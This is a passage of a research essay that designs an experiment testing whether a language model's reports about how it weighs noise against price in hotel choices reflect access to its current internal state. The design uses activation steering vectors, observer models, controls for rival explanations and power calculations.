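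To rule out reports based on a stored preference, the researchers next change how A weighs noise in a single decision. They look for a vector that makes noise more attractive, and add it to A's activations only while A reads the descriptions of two hotels. They remove it before asking anything. The vector is suitable if it changes A's choices by the intended amount, for example by adding 50 to the weight for noise:

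| Guest | Price | Noise, normally | Noise, with the vector | Which counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −60 | +30 | +80 | Normally price, with the vector noise |
| Ben | −60 | −80 | −30 | Normally noise, with the vector price |

The researchers ask A whether noise or price matters more in the decision. The vector changes the right answer for both guests, but in opposite directions. If the vector only makes A more likely to talk about noise, A will be right about Ada and wrong about Ben. If A relies on a stored preference, it will keep giving its normal answers and be wrong about both. If A's reports depend on the altered weighting, it will be right about both.

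Such a vector may be hard to find. If every candidate also changes the weight for price, or garbles A's answers, the experiment can't go ahead.

### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favors the rival | What the control requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guesses from the prompt | A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt | The classifier is as accurate as A | Prompts and correct answers |
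| A relies on general knowledge of how models like it choose | Other models trained on A's choices, with measured similarity to A | A similar model describes A equally well | Fine-tuning |
| Training taught A the report alongside the preference | Changing the weight with a vector, with no further training | A's choices change but its reports don't | Access to activations |
| A leans towards one answer | Forced choices with balanced answers, and a count of false alarms | A gives the same answer with and without the vector | Many trials |
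| A misreads the question | Several wordings | Accuracy depends on the wording | Many trials |
| A notices only that something is odd | A sentence in the prompt that shifts A's choices as much as the vector does | A detects both changes but can't tell them apart or say what changed | Access to activations, for the comparison |

Because the weights are random, the prompt-based classifier should score near 50%. The classifier is still worth running because A may learn the weights imperfectly and fall back on its earlier preferences, which a classifier could predict.

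Concept injection experiments often compare a model's report with what the experimenter did, without testing how well an outsider would have guessed. They therefore lack the comparison that made Nisbett and Wilson's findings informative, although Binder and colleagues and others used observers to study self-prediction. In the hotel experiment, the observers should range from an unrelated model to a near twin, which starts from the same model as A and learns from A's choices in a different order. The researchers can measure the similarity of two models by how closely their choices agree for guests new to both.

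This comparison is useful mainly for ordinary decisions. Turning the vector on doesn't change the text, so an observer who sees only the text can't detect it. A will beat such an observer if its reports respond to the vector at all. Under Song and colleagues' strict definition, A would also have to beat a simple classifier that reads its activations.

**Response bias.** In one version of the injection experiment by Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B answered that nothing had happened in 100% of trials without an injection and 91% of trials with one. Researchers learn little from asking such a model a yes-or-no question. A choice between "noise" and "price" has no obvious default. If each is correct half the time, a model that always says "price" will score 50%.

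**Wording.** Singh and colleagues tried two wordings on Qwen3-32B, and only one reproduced the pattern that Lindsey found in Claude. In the hotel experiment, A might take "counts for more" to mean "differs more between these two hotels". The researchers can prevent this by making the hotels differ equally in noise and price, relative to the full range of each. They should also ask some easy questions, such as which hotel is cheaper, to check that A can still answer questions about what it has read.

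A can't answer the main question just by noticing that something is odd, because that doesn't reveal whether noise has become more or less important. Instead of tampering with A's activations, the researchers could change the weighting with a matching sentence in the prompt, such as one saying that Ada wants a lively evening. If A reports the new weighting correctly after either kind of change, it has information about the weighting itself. To show that A also recognizes tampering with its activations, the researchers would have to ask it which kind of change had occurred.

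### What each pattern of results would mean

| Ordinary decisions | Decisions with the vector | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, the observers and the prompt classifier do equally well | Reports don't change | A uses evidence that others have |
| A does better than all of them | Reports don't change | A has a stored preference, or learned the reports separately |
| A does at least as well as the observers | Reports follow the new weighting, and answers about another model don't | A has access to the current weighting |
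| Any result | Reports follow the new weighting, but answers about another model change just as much | Unclear |
| A is at chance | A is at chance, but answers the easy questions | A has no access that it can use to answer these questions |

The question about another model comes from a control by Lederman and Mahowald. After the vector has been on, the researchers ask A what a different model would weigh more heavily when choosing for Ada. If this answer changes too, the vector may have affected everything A says about noise and price, or A may have detected its own new weighting and attributed it to the other model.

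Reports that don't change are also ambiguous, because the researchers may have added the vector too late in the computation. In the inaccurate reporters that Atkinson and colleagues studied, the newly trained parameters mattered most for choices at layer 49 of 64 and for reports at layer 38. In the accurate reporters, they mattered most for both at layer 38. A vector added at layer 45 might therefore change a model's choices but come too late to affect its reports. The researchers should try earlier layers before concluding that the reports don't depend on the weighting.

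The layers where training stores a preference may affect the model's access to it. Qwen3-14B's reports were much more accurate when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they also trained later ones.

A score well below 50% needs a separate explanation. Atkinson and colleagues found that the reports of their 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with the models' choices, and they could not explain why. A model that is reliably wrong has some relevant information, even if its reports are backwards, so the analysis should test for scores both above and below chance.

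Looking inside the model can help, but it won't be enough to decide an individual case. Atkinson and colleagues measured how far choices and reports share parameters. Their measure separated groups of accurate and inaccurate reporters, but within one model, across 100 characters, it correlated only .20 with the accuracy of the reports (95% interval from .01 to .38).

### How many questions are enough

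Suppose A is right about 62% of ordinary decisions and the best observer is right about 58%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,350 independent questions for each model

Researchers need fewer questions if both models answer the same ones and usually agree. For example, about 980 questions are enough if A alone is right on 12% of them and the observer alone is right on 8%.

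However, questions about the same guest are not independent. If A has learned Ada's preferences badly, it will get many of the questions about Ada wrong. With ten questions per guest and a correlation of 0.1 between the results for the same guest, the researchers have to multiply the 2,350 by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, which gives about 4,470 questions. This is why the example has 450 guests. Asking more questions about fewer guests would not help much, because at that correlation 100 guests provide no more information than 1,000 independent questions, however many questions the researchers ask about each.

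Researchers should also train each model several times, because a comparison between one run of A and one run of an observer might reflect luck in training. When Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations on two Gemma-4 models, some runs of the 31B model produced both accurate choices and accurate reports. In all the other runs where the model learned the choices well, its reports correlated at most .3 with its choices.

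Showing that A has no advantage takes a different test. If both models answer 500 independent questions and score 60%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. The difference is not significant, but A could still have an advantage of 5 points. In an equivalence test, the researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 4 points. They can claim that the models are practically equal only if the whole 90% interval lies between −4 and +4. (The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% risk of error at each end.)

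If the models are equal at 60%, the researchers need about 2,570 independent questions per model for an 80% chance of passing this test. With a margin of 2 points, they need about 10,300. They have to fix the margin in advance, because otherwise they could choose one that fits their results.

If the researchers also ask A whether anything has altered its activations, they need a separate set of trials without a vector to measure how often it wrongly answers "yes". To be 95% confident that this false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need A to answer "no" in all of about 300 independent trials.

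### Changing the examples but not the state

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper by Konrad, proposes a further requirement. A report about an intervention should stay the same when the examples in the prompt change but the intervention doesn't. Konrad made vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm, and recorded how three small open models answered questions with each vector added. Then, with no vector added, the models had to say how they would answer under one of these emotions. Some prompts included sample answers the model had given under a different emotion.

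The score for each report was:

source pull = word overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − word overlap with the named emotion's answer

Without sample answers, the average scores ranged from −.025 to −.012, so the reports were very slightly closer to the right answers. With four sample answers from the wrong emotion, the average scores ranged from +.030 to +.114. When the models first had to correctly identify the emotion the samples came from, the scores returned to around zero.

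The result shows that examples can easily change a model's answer, but it is weak evidence about introspection. The models had no vector in their activations when they answered, so they were predicting a state they were not in. Their predictions were also poor from the start. They scored −.02, which reflects almost no knowledge of what the vector would do, since the answers a model actually gave under the named emotion scored between −.75 and −.96.

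The rule for passing is also too lenient. A model passes if the interval around its score includes zero, so a small, noisy experiment makes passing easier. A score of zero means only that the report is as close to the wrong answer as to the right one. A better rule would first require accurate reports, then use an equivalence test to show that changing the examples makes little difference.

In the hotel experiment, researchers could put example questions and answers about other guests before the question about Ada. Most of the answers would be "noise" in one version and "price" in another. They would also have to measure A's choices with the same examples in the prompt, because the examples might change how A weighs noise. If the examples do change this, A's report should change too.

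The method in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) also has this problem. Four leading models worked on an impossible task with a tool that had no effect on it. The tool's description promised relief in one condition and was neutral in the other. Szeider argues that a faithful self-report should be the same in both, and concludes that the models' explanations fail this test. But the models read the description, so it may change their internal states as well as their reports, much as the descriptions of Storms and Nisbett's dummy pills seem to have affected insomniacs' sleep.

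Another way to tighten the design would be to restore both the observers and the time gap from the 1977 studies. A system with a lasting memory would predict its own choices in later sessions, and researchers would keep the predictions hidden from it. Observers would predict the same choices from a fuller record of the system's past than the system has. This design avoids any side effects of injection. But a person can predict what she will order next week because she knows her habits, so success would show self-modeling and not necessarily access to a present state. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged between sessions.

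### Whether training creates the ability

Singh and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning because, they argue, fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task, and so can show only what developers can induce in a model. They cite a version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers had trained to notice injections. It detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms, far more than models detect without such training, so its score is not evidence about ordinary models.

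The hotel experiment can hardly avoid one round of training, because the researchers have to plant preferences that nobody could guess. Training A to report those preferences isn't always necessary, since Atkinson and colleagues got accurate reports without it. However, their main 32B model used the best of 15 training configurations, which they selected partly because its reports were accurate. Their result therefore shows that accurate reports can emerge without training A to give them, but not how often this happens.

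If untrained reports are at chance, the researchers can add training on reports as a second stage, and give the observers the same training. A few things would help them judge whether they had brought out an existing ability or created a new one:

- **The amount of training.** Plunkett and colleagues used only 50 examples of correct reports in each round, while Binder and colleagues used 30,000. An improvement after 50 examples is more likely to draw on something the model could already do.
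- **Training with shuffled answers.** If this improves the reports as much as training with correct ones, the model learned only the format.
- **New kinds of state.** A model that has learned to report how it weighs hotels could try to report something different, such as which of two words it was about to write. Success would suggest a more general ability.

Training can also change the behavior that the reports describe. A model that learns to predict itself might become more predictable, which would raise its score without improving its self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues checked for this by choosing prompts on which the trained and untrained models' behavior varied about equally, and their results held.

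The purpose of the test determines how serious the objection is. If the purpose is to find out whether today's models introspect, an ability that appears only after thousands of training examples is weak evidence. But a developer who wants a model that can explain its decisions may not mind training it, as long as its reports still match its decisions when something changes them.

### Success without introspection

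A could pass every control in a way that many people would not call introspection, such as estimating its weights by self-simulation. Written reasoning makes this easier. When Atkinson and colleagues let their 32B model reason before reporting, even early versions that had done badly without reasoning gave comparatively accurate reports. The main test should therefore allow no written reasoning. If researchers do allow it, they should show it to an observer, who may be able to reach the same answer from it.

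*Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper, argues that accurate self-monitoring is not enough for introspection. One of its arguments is that a person who introspects a pain cannot be wrong about whose pain it is, but a language model can make this kind of mistake because its self-reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system.

This is a good objection to tests in which a model judges its own writing. It is weaker against the hotel experiment, because the text is the same with and without the vector. A might still attribute its own altered weighting to another model, which is one reason to ask about other models too.

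The paper also argues that language models lack a lasting subject who could have self-knowledge, and that a definition based on self-monitoring would include many systems that plainly don't introspect. Comșa and Shanahan use a much broader definition, under which a model could introspect by running a hidden procedure to assess its own uncertainty and then reporting the result.

The hotel experiment can't settle this disagreement because it measures whether information about a decision reaches the report, not whether there is a subject who knows it. That is enough for someone who wants to know why a model chose a hotel, but it doesn't justify treating the model's reports as evidence that it is conscious, which is the paper's main concern.

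### Who could run it

The hotel experiment needs 22,500 example choices for each round of training. A also has to give 40,500 short answers, one for each combination of 4,500 questions, three wordings and three conditions (no vector, the noise vector and a random vector of the same size). This is a modest amount of computing for a medium-sized open model, although the observers and repeated training multiply it. Finding a vector that changes one weight and little else would probably take the most work.

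Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test different wordings, count false alarms and change the examples. They can also train a prompt classifier on an ordinary computer. Observer models require fine-tuning, which some companies sell for closed models. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. Outside researchers may also be unable to tell how closely two closed models are related, though they can compare the models' choices.

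Only people with access to a model's activations can add a vector, and for closed models that usually means the developer's staff. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment directly because the Claude models' activations were not accessible outside Anthropic, so they used open models. The developer's staff could add the vectors while outside researchers write the questions, fix the margin and score the answers. The outside researchers would still need to see how the vector affected the model's choices, because an unchanged report means little if the vector had no effect.
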